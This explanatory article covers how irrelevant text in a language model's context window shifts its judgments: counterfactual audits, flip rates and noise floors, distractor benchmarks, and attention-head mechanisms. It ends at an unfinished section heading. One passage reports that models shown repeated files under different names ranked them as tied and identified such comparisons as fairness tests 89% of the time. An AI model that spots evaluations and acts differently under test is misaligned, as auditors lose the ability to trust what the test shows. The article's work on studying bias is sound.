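# How irrelevant information in the context window changes a language model's judgments

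## What makes information irrelevant, and how is its effect on a model measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its training, which fixed the numbers inside the model before it was used, and on its context window, which is all the text the model can read when it produces an answer. People now use these models to screen job applications, assess patients, grade essays and advise on loans. In each of these jobs, the context window can contain text that should not affect the result. Researchers have run a growing number of experiments to measure how much such text does affect it.

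### What a context window holds

The question a person types is often a small part of the context window. Anthropic's developer page for Claude, *Context windows*, lists what else counts toward it: the operator's standing instructions, every earlier message and reply, documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model can call, and the results those tools return. Web pages retrieved in a search are included too, and products with a memory feature add notes from past conversations before the user's first message. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the model processes the whole window again at every turn. A remark from the start of a conversation is therefore still present forty messages later, unless the software has summarised or deleted it. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a limit of one million tokens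 for Claude Fable 5.2, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

A stray passage can affect a model's judgment because most language models are transformers, which let every token attend to every other token. This makes n² pairs in a window of n tokens, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. Attending roughly means computing a weight for each piece of text already in the window and mixing in information from it in that proportion. A passage about the weather may get a tiny weight when the question is about a loan, but no separate step filters out irrelevant text beforehand. The model has to learn from training how little weight to give such a passage, and it learns this imperfectly.

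### Three things that go by the name "irrelevant"

Suppose a bank asks a model whether to approve a car loan. The applicant's file gives their income, debts and payment history, and records that they are Black. The context window also holds a news item about a flood in another country, left over from an earlier search. The instructions list "approve" as option A and "refuse" as option B. Researchers have called the news item, the applicant's race, and the labeling and order of the options irrelevant, but for different reasons.

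The flood is non-evidential information, meaning it has no bearing on the right answer. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as reproduced in Indiana University's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence*, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The flood is irrelevant by this test because it doesn't make repayment more or less likely.

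Race might well pass that test. According to a summary in KDnuggets' *Patterns in credit payment histories* (2007), the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found that Black and Hispanic Americans had lower credit scores on average than non-Hispanic whites, and that people with lower scores tended to miss more payments later. So race probably correlates with repayment, at least before a lender looks at anything else in the file. But the federal consumer finance agency's rule, the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, forbids American lenders to consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction unless other law makes an exception. Race is therefore excluded information, which is information that may correlate with the outcome but that the decision-maker ought not to use. Courts make the same distinction, since Rule 403 lets a judge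 exclude relevant evidence, as Pace University's *Federal Rule of Evidence 401* notes.

People decide what belongs on the excluded list, and the list can be oddly specific. Under the same credit rules, a lender may ask whether there is a telephone in the applicant's home but not whether the number is in the directory. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided it does not count old age against anyone. The rules also cover neutral-looking criteria designed as proxies (permitted details from which an excluded fact can be inferred), but not neutral criteria that unintentionally affect one group more severely. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the agency gave up the statistical analysis it had used to find such unintended effects.

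The order of "approve" and "refuse" gives no information about anyone. It is part of the presentation, like wording, layout and a candidate's position in a list. Some models are very sensitive to order. When *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) exchanged options A and B in a set of questions about social stereotypes, the small open model gpt-oss-20B changed its choice in 2.5% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the type of question, and Qwen3.5-9B in 40% to 67%. An experimenter can delete the flood or race from a prompt, but not presentation. The options have to come in some order, so the experimenter can only compare one order with another.

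These distinctions determine what counts as a mistake. If the flood or the order of the options changes the recommendation, the model has made an error, because the right answer did not change. If race changes the recommendation, the model is doing something forbidden, even if it predicts repayment slightly better as a result. Accuracy scores can reveal the first problem, but they may be higher for a model that uses race.

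### Counterfactual pairs, flips and the noise floor

The basic test of whether a piece of information affects a model is to compare its responses to a counterfactual pair, two prompts that are identical except for that information. Labour economists used this design before language models existed, sending employers identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names and counting the replies. With a model, an experimenter can run the same comparison thousands of times in an afternoon.

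Measuring the effect of an irrelevant detail requires inputs that are identical except for that detail, which is harder to ensure than it looks. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models hiring, lending and medical triage files that differed only in the applicant's name. In one side experiment with reworded instructions, Black names appeared to do worse by 0.32, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. Comparing like with like reduced the gap to 0.01. They also found that the versions being compared should go in separate prompts. When a model was shown the same file several times under different names and asked for a ranking, it ranked the copies as tied every time, and it did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. Asked afterwards in an open question what the request had been for, the models described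 these comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time.

A flip is a case in which the answer changes between the two prompts, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which that happens. The flip rate is easy to misread because a model's answer can also change when the prompt stays the same. Most systems choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce "approve" on one run and "refuse" on the next. The amount of change caused by this random sampling is called the noise floor. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Instability Floors* by running identical prompts about sixteen invented patients through a clinical model ten times each. Two runs disagreed about a yes-or-no action in 8.7% of comparisons. The figure was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a judgment for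 which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. In the main model, 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and action gave the same answer all ten times, and the disagreement came from the other 21, which were borderline cases.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes a model's repeated judgments more consistent but not always identical. At this setting, three of four models on a local machine gave the same judgment every time a comparison was repeated. A model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent judgments in 2.3% of comparisons. Earlier work attributes such inconsistencies to tiny arithmetic differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing.

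It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and call the rest the effect. The algebra is less friendly. Let a model approve an application with probability p without the extra information and q with it. Two runs of the original prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and likewise 2q(1 − q) for the altered one. For one run of each, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)².

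A shift in the chance of approval adds only its square to the flip rate, so a ten-point shift adds one point. If a model approves 80% of the time without the item and 90% with it, two runs of the original prompt disagree 32% of the time, but a run with the item and a run without it disagree only 26% of the time. The flip rate is then below the floor that the experimenter would normally have measured, even though the item has a real effect. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore no evidence that the model ignores the item.

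A better test is whether more answers moved from "approve" to "refuse" than the other way. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, complain that audits rarely compare the flips they find with those that occur when the same prompt is rerun. Their audit compares patients on the same case and the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random sampling, and reports this baseline rate beside the result. Many effects do exceed the baseline. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), choices shifted by 1.1 percentage points on average when unchanged triage dilemmas were rerun, while the influences under test moved them by 15.0.

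Measuring the direction of changes can also miss an effect, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If a stray news item turns five approvals into refusals and five refusals into approvals, the bank's approval rate stays the same even though ten people received a different answer. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern when they put meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. The average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on one benchmark changed by 0.0 points. But its chance of answering each question correctly moved by 4.3 points on average, after a correction for noise, and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-hit tenth of questions. The correction is needed because the sizes of changes don't cancel, so chance alone produces a positive average. The researchers estimated that average by comparing runs without the made-up words with each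 other, and subtracted it.

### Logits, for changes too small to flip an answer

A model can lean toward a different answer without giving it. To see the lean, researchers look at logits, the scores that a model assigns to possible answers before it converts them into probabilities. When there are two possible answers, the difference between their logits is the natural logarithm of the odds. If that difference is d, the probability of the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A shift of one logit thus multiplies the odds by about 2.7, wherever they start. In probabilities it looks large in the middle of the scale and small at the ends:

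| Probability before | One logit up | One logit down |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 80% | 92% | 60% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97% |

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-32B short professional biographies, asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse, and then swapped every gendered word. Changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a logit. Yet the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a neutral rewording did, because the model usually gave one profession such a high probability that a half-logit shift didn't change its answer. Judged by flips alone, the model would have seemed almost unbiased. For a biography where it gave both professions equal probability, the same shift would lower "professor" from 50% to 38%. Measuring log-odds requires the model's probabilities,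 however, and some companies don't release them, so outsiders have to estimate them by asking the same question many times.

### What a paired test leaves open

A paired test compares two answers with each other, not with the truth. If the news item flips the loan decision, one of the two decisions was wrong, but the pair does not show which. The added information can even improve an answer, as the made-up words sometimes did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, with no flips and a noise floor of zero. *Belief-Sim* (2026) adds that a model with few flips may still encode a person's group indirectly, through the beliefs it associates with that person. Finding the right answer takes outside evidence, such as whether the borrower repaid. If the question is only whether a model disregarded an item, the reference can be a blinded copy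 of the model that never received it.

The other gap is that changing a patient's sex in a prompt also changes the wording, and models react to changes in wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of answers flipped. When they instead kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, 14.1% flipped, and the difference between the two rates is well within chance. They conclude that every such test needs a rewording control, a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the edit under test. The number of tokens has to match because larger paraphrases can flip more answers. On one triage question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% to 60% of the text.

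Comparing an effect with that of a paraphrase is a stricter test than comparing it with sampling noise. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of medical advice, 14 of 24 effects exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. On a set of high-stakes social decisions, some demographic labels shifted Llama models' outputs by as much as a full logit, but none of the 14 contrasts stood out from the effect of rewording. The method can detect an effect when there is one. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender words flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers.

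The paraphrase control is not conclusive. A paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which inflates the baseline and hides real effects, and the medical samples were small. The control also tests something narrower than what an applicant would care about. Someone whose loan depends on the name on the form has a grievance even if rewording a sentence would have hurt the application just as much. The effect would count as discrimination if it pushed answers in one direction, as in the professor and nurse biographies, since harmless rewording should push them both ways.

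Even when a model's answers shift in a consistent direction, the shift may depend more on the cue used to signal a group than on the group itself. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled race to three models through first names, dialect, past conversations or a plain statement, in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The shifts in answers for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the shifts for the same group under different types of cue had a correlation of only about 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers under some cues and less favourable ones under others.

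## Do unrelated passages still make current models answer wrongly?

Unrelated passages still make current models answer wrongly. When a long meaningless text precedes a question, the strongest models' average accuracy barely changes, but some individual answers change a great deal. Text on a subject similar to the question's does more harm and also lowers average accuracy.

### The arithmetic tests

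*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, which added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic word problems from a standard collection called GSM8K. According to the summary in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), accuracy dropped significantly, even on problems that the models had solved without the sentence. Showing the model example problems that contained irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

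A year later, researchers at Apple tested models on math problems with added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the correct answer. One problem in their paper *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) asked how many kiwis a boy had picked over three days, and mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Across the models tested, such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

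Models from 2025 still made these mistakes on problems that needed several steps. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems as networks of linked quantities, such as the numbers of shops on different campuses, so they could add any number of irrelevant quantities without changing the ones needed for the answer. On five-step problems, going from one extra quantity to fifteen cut Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Under the strict scoring, one faulty equation made the whole solution count as wrong. The share of correct final answers also fell, but stayed relatively high.

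### Ten thousand tokens of made-up words

An extra number in an arithmetic problem looks like part of the calculation, so a hurried pupil might make some of the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues instead used made-up words, which have no meaning to misread. They generated strings of three to eight random letters, removed any that were common English words, and joined the rest into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They then placed one of these texts before each question, as a separate message.

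The questions came from four sets: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from specialists) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each set. They answered each question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, twice for each text. Reasoning was off, or at its lowest setting in models that didn't allow that.

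For each question i, let Δᵢ be the change in the model's chance of answering correctly, averaged over the ten texts. A negative Δᵢ means that the text hurt. With N questions, the two measures are

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / N, where n = N

worst-tail degradation = −(average Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ).

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of ten questions right. Adding irrelevant text to the window raises that chance to 90% on two questions, lowers it to 10% on two others, and doesn't change it on the other six. The average change is (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4)/10 = 0, so the model's expected accuracy stays at 50%. Instability, the average size of the changes regardless of direction, is 1.6/10 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. Worst-tail degradation is 40 percentage points, because the worst tenth is a single question, whose chance fell by 0.4.

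The real results look like a milder version of this. On GPQA-Diamond they were as follows, with the last two columns corrected for the noise floor:

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
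| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average score changed by less than one point on each of the four question sets. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3.0 points on average, but on its 19 worst-hit questions the chance of a correct answer fell by 53.2 points more than noise would explain. Some averages changed more, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points from reading nonsense and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 on the short factual questions.

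The noise correction is rough. For gpt-oss-120b it gives an instability of 1.2 and an average change of −2.1, but the true average size of the changes can't be smaller than the size of the average change. The researchers therefore also measured the worst tail by using half of the runs to pick the worst-hit questions and the other half to measure the damage. This removes the bias from picking questions that did badly by chance. The result was 61.7 points for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA-Diamond and 15.6 for GPT-5.5, so the tail is not an artefact of the correction.

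Unrelated passages affect different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' question-by-question changes averaged 0.00. Noise does not explain this, because the correlation between two halves of the same model's runs averaged 0.73. An operator therefore can't find the fragile cases by testing a different model. Looking for ambiguous questions doesn't help either, because ambiguity predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change. A model's own uncertainty weakly predicted the size of the change but did not predict its direction.

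In one failure, GPT-5.4 had to calculate 22 / 2 + 9. Without the made-up words, it first answered 19, then worked through the sum and corrected itself to 20. With the made-up words, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and did not correct the mistake. Calculation slips made up 62% of the new errors that the researchers classified for this model on MMLU-Pro.

Models can become less stable as they become more accurate. In the open model OLMo 3, whose developers publish intermediate versions, instability emerged during the first stage of training as accuracy rose. It increased again when the developers trained the model to follow instructions and to match people's preferences. The finished versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B were also less stable than their base models. GPT-5.5 combines high accuracy with low instability, but a rising benchmark score is not evidence that a model is becoming more stable.

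### Text that resembles the question

Made-up words isolate the effect, but few real context windows contain them. A search more often returns a passage on the right subject that doesn't answer the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of distractor on eleven tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use: a random document, a random earlier chat, and a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average of the eleven scores was 80 with no distractor, 74 with a random document, 67 with a random chat and 57 with the passage written to resemble the question.

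The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 80%", is for one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and uses the harmonic mean of eleven scores. A single score near zero can greatly lower this kind of average, and the model scored 0.8 out of 100 on one tool-use test. The plain average of the same scores still falls substantially, from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random distractors are enough to make a model misaligned, citing Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of stereotyped answers. In their results table, however, 60.5 is the score with lookalike passages, and the score with a random document is 90.0. A passage that resembles a question about stereotypes may well change the model's answer, but this is a weaker finding than misalignment caused by any unrelated text.

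Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b, which allows a rough comparison of their results. The model's GPQA-Diamond score fell 2.9 points when Lee and colleagues added a random document, and 2.1 points when Zhang and colleagues added made-up words. A random chat lowered it by 12.3 points. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that, of the four kinds of irrelevant text they tried on GPT-5.4, a history of other questions and answers caused the most instability. They suggest this is because its format closely matches the task.

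In one example from *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, hid a sentence in a long text and asked 18 models what writing advice the narrator's college classmate had given. The distractors were similar sentences that gave advice from a college professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice the narrator no longer believed in. Even one distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. The Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave one of the wrong answers with confidence.

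A small share of misleading passages, which are on topic but don't contain the answer, can cause much of the loss in accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled a window of 128,000 tokens with short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied how many of the others were on topic. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first tenth of the misleading passages caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected if each did equal harm. Most other combinations of model and question set also lost a disproportionate amount when the first misleading passages were added.

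The researchers derive this shape from the way attention works. A model's attention weights add up to one, so passages compete for them. If p is the share of distractors that are on topic, the attention left for the right passage is roughly

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where a is the combined pull of the distractors if all of them were unrelated to the question, b is their pull if all were on topic, and c is the pull of the rest of the prompt. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that look up information, the researchers measured b at about 340 times a when the unrelated text was simple filler. When a tenth of the distractors are on topic, they therefore exert 0.1 × 340 / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9), or 97%, of the distractors' total pull. The remaining nine tenths have little attention left to take. Accuracy doesn't follow attention exactly, and the researchers tested only open models, none of them among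 the strongest, but the formula does predict the steep start and the long flat stretch after it.

### Length by itself

A longer window usually contains more distractors, so the effects of length and content are hard to separate. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate them by checking whether the model could still retrieve the information it needed. They put a problem's facts at the start of the window and the question at the end, with essays in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, about as many as in a short window, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

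Replacing the essays with blank spaces did not remove the problem. In one example, a model had to calculate x₃ given that x₁ is 100, x₂ equals x₁, and x₃ is x₂ + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it correctly wrote that x₂ is 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x₂. Accuracy still fell when the researchers blocked models from attending to the filler at all, leaving only the distance between the facts and the question, so the filler's content cannot have caused the drop in those runs.

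It is less clear how much of this effect remains in current models. Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 tokens and saw almost no change in GPT-5.5's average score. One difference is that they kept each problem in one piece, after the filler. But Du and colleagues found a similar drop when they moved the facts next to the question, so the gap between facts and question is not the whole explanation. I suspect the choice of model matters more, though neither study tests this directly. The larger models of 2024 already varied widely in how they responded to filler. With 30,000 spaces in the window, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on a set of multiple-choice questions where Claude 3.5 lost 67.6, and Gemini gained 6.2 points on school arithmetic.

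Length clearly mattered when the window contained on-topic distractors. Gao and colleagues shrank the window from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of on-topic distractors fixed. Accuracy rose steadily, by about the same amount whether that share was 20%, 50% or 80%. This complicates the case for removing distractors before the model reads, since much of the benefit may come from having less text. Chroma compared prompts of about 113,000 tokens, taken from a test of chat memory, with versions cut to the roughly 300 relevant tokens. Every family of models did better on the short versions, but the long versions also required the model to find the relevant remarks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

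Irrelevant text seems to reduce accuracy most on tasks that require combining several facts. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) reports a small experiment in which GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that draw on several documents fell from 57.5% to 30.5% as irrelevant text lengthened the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On questions with the answer in a single passage, accuracy fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%. The researchers kept a stretch of up to 256 tokens around each answer, which may sometimes have left out a fact needed for the multi-document questions.

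Even ten tokens of made-up words caused measurable instability in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-5.4's worst tail kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Longer texts also disturbed different questions than short ones did. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Passing a test with a short irrelevant text is therefore little guarantee that a model will pass with a long one.

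### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but the evidence on whether this protects them looks contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found that a little reasoning, compared with none, sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation in GPT-5.4. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. But Lee and colleagues report that when distractors are present, accuracy falls as models spend more tokens on reasoning.

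Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on the same questions, while Lee and colleagues sorted questions by how closely the distractor resembled them. Lee and colleagues found that closer resemblance went with both longer reasoning and more errors. A confusing passage could cause both, so their result doesn't show that the same model would have done better by reasoning less.

Reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. High effort largely eliminated GPT-5.4's calculation errors, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. On short factual questions, step-by-step thinking reduced GPT-4.1's worst-tail degradation only from 11.8 points to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning does little to recover a fact that the model has misremembered.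 Chroma likewise found that reasoning raised scores on both long and short prompts but did not close the gap between them.

Irrelevant text can also change how much a model reasons. With the made-up words in the context window, gpt-oss-120b at high effort wrote 20% fewer reasoning tokens on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-5.4 at high effort wrote about 10% more. Neither model's average accuracy changed by more than half a point.

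### Safety judges that barely moved

The clearest contrary evidence concerns LLM judges, which are language models used to grade, rank or approve things. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges whether users' requests were safe. Some requests contained slang or references from after July 2024, and a short note explained the unfamiliar term. Correct notes raised the judges' average F1 score, which counts both missed unsafe requests and false alarms, by 0.06. Shuffling the notes, so that each request came with an explanation of something else, caused no notable drop.

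This is good evidence that a short irrelevant note doesn't necessarily make a judge less accurate overall. The result covers 13 models from several companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it held on a second dataset in four other languages. But F1 is an aggregate, so opposite changes can cancel out, as they do in average accuracy, and individual verdicts did flip. In the multilingual dataset, adding a note left the judges' verdicts unchanged on more than 70% of requests. Flips were about twice as common in the dataset with new slang. Some of those flips must be noise, since the judges' verdicts varied a little between runs even at temperature zero.

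The judges also held steady when they should have changed their verdicts. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe" in the instructions, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts in the multilingual dataset, although the new definitions called for changes in more than 15%. The judges seem to rely on a boundary learned in training, which protects them from irrelevant notes but also makes them slow to follow relevant instructions. Models that have to work out an answer from the text, as in the arithmetic tests, can rely less on a judgment learned in training.

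### Small errors over many steps

A change of one or two points looks harmless in a single answer. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, may make hundreds of decisions with search results, error messages and old files in its window. GPT-5.5's results on MMLU-Pro give a rough idea of the rate to use. Its instability was 2.4 points and its average change was +0.3, so the gains add up to about 1.35 points and the losses to about 1.05. Suppose, then, that irrelevant text spoils 1% of the steps that an agent would otherwise get right. If the steps are independent, the chance that it spoils at least one of n steps is

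1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 10% for ten steps, 39% for fifty and 63% for a hundred. The gains on other questions offer little comfort here. A step that the agent would have got right anyway can't improve, and a lucky answer at step 12 doesn't restore a file that the agent deleted at step 8.

A real agent's risk of error can be lower or higher than in this calculation. Agents often notice a mistake and retry, which lowers the risk. But each wrong result also stays in the context window, and the model reads it again in later steps. Lee and colleagues found that giving models tools, such as a search function and a calculator, improved their performance on clean problems but worsened it when the window contained distractors.

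## What happens inside a model when it reads something unrelated?

Researchers can partly trace how unrelated text changes an answer, because they can inspect and alter the numbers inside an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) while it runs. The most detailed tracing so far covers small models and simple prompts such as "The capital of Germany is".

### How earlier words reach the answer

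A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then adds to that list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, write one layer's work roughly as

new sum = old sum + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

An attention head moves information between positions by mixing information from the tokens it attends to, in proportion to their attention weights, and adding the result to the current position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which also contributes to position bias. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and adds associations, such as information about the country at the position of "Germany".

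To continue "The capital of Germany is", the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary from the residual stream at the last word, "is". That word carries no information about Germany, so attention heads have to move that information there from earlier words. If "Computers are useful" comes first, the heads can also move information about computers.

### Words gain probability just by appearing

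Niu and colleagues gave five models simple factual questions with a sentence or a single random word placed in front. Any word in the added text became a more likely answer, even when it made no sense as one. They call this contextual entrainment. In Llama-3.1-8B, an irrelevant sentence raised the logit of its key word by 4.9 on average, and a random word raised its own logit by 4.0.

These shifts are large, but they start from very low probabilities. The irrelevant sentence multiplied its key word's probability by about 30, from 0.008% to 0.25%, while the right answer fell from 38% to 35%. A word is more likely to mislead the model if it could plausibly be the answer. For example, "Japan is in Asia" can draw the model toward "Asia" when it is asked which continent Greece is on. False statements promoted their key words more than true ones did. But a sentence of the same type as the question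 can help. Llama continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russian made "Spanish" its top answer.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each one. They looked for the smallest set that, when switched off, made the model favour the right answer over the distracting word. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 heads. Switching these off moved the distracting word, on average, from about 38th place among possible next tokens to about 1,290th, close to the 1,757th place it held without any added text. The model's other abilities barely suffered. The sets for other types of question had between 30 and 110 heads. The capital-city set is not unique, since five repeat searches gave sets that overlapped by only 32% to 55%, though chance would give 3% to 5%.

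The effect of model size on entrainment depends on the kind of distracting text. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) reports that larger models in the Cerebras-GPT family resist meaningful distracting sentences better but copy meaningless tokens more strongly.

### Why "Berlin" loses support

Entrainment explains why "Computers" gains, but not why the logit of "Berlin" itself falls. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, investigated that fall in five small base models, meaning models without the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. They divide added text into five classes, and measured these shifts for the Germany question:

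| Class | Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (states the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related (same kind of fact, another country) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random (a stray word) | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
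| Counterfactual (states a false answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered this logit almost as much as the false claim about Munich did. But a drop matters less if the logits of rival answers also fall. Across the factual questions, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit in Llama by 1.45 on average but reduced its lead over the strongest rival by only 0.28, which cuts the right answer's odds against that rival by about a quarter. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lead grew by 0.33. Irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens had a larger effect, reducing the lead by 0.7 to 1.3 in all five models.

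The researchers first found that the irrelevant text does not erase what the model has retrieved about Germany. The MLPs add associations at the position of "Germany" about as strongly as they do without that text. They also add associations at the position of "Computers", even though the question has nothing to do with computers.

Copying heads then carry content from "Computers" to the last position. To confirm this, the researchers swapped the information at one source word while holding the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted toward the new word. Other heads, in the middle layers, are more selective, and gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a right answer stated in the added text but only about 1% to unrelated filler. Support for "Berlin" still falls, even though part of the network separates useful text from useless text.

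To locate the loss, Kukreja and colleagues scored every head by multiplying the share of its attention that goes to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct contribution to the right answer's logit. A head that gives the text 20% of its attention and adds 0.5 less to the logit for "Berlin" scores 0.1 on that prompt. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. In Llama, none of the top twenty is among the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities, and twenty heads chosen at random would include 0.7 of them on average.

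Intrusion heads lower the logit for "Berlin" mainly by adding less of the support they normally draw from the question, rather than by adding something that counts against it. In GPT-2 XL, a set of twenty such heads contributed 2.95 less to the right answer's logit after a short irrelevant sentence. Only 0.04 of that drop came directly from the sentence, and nearly all the rest came from the weaker support.

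Dilution, in which the new text takes attention that the question would otherwise get, fits the results for GPT-2 XL but fits those for Llama poorly. In GPT-2 XL, the text took 25 percentage points of these heads' attention, 9 of them from the words that specify what the question asks for. In Llama, the text took 9 points, but 8 came from a marker at the start of the prompt, so the question lost very little attention.

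Intrusion heads also matter much more in some models than in others. When the researchers restored the outputs that the top twenty heads produce without the irrelevant sentence, they recovered 93% of the lost logit in GPT-2 XL, but 24% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. Most of the loss in those two models must therefore come from elsewhere.

### Two repairs and what they cost

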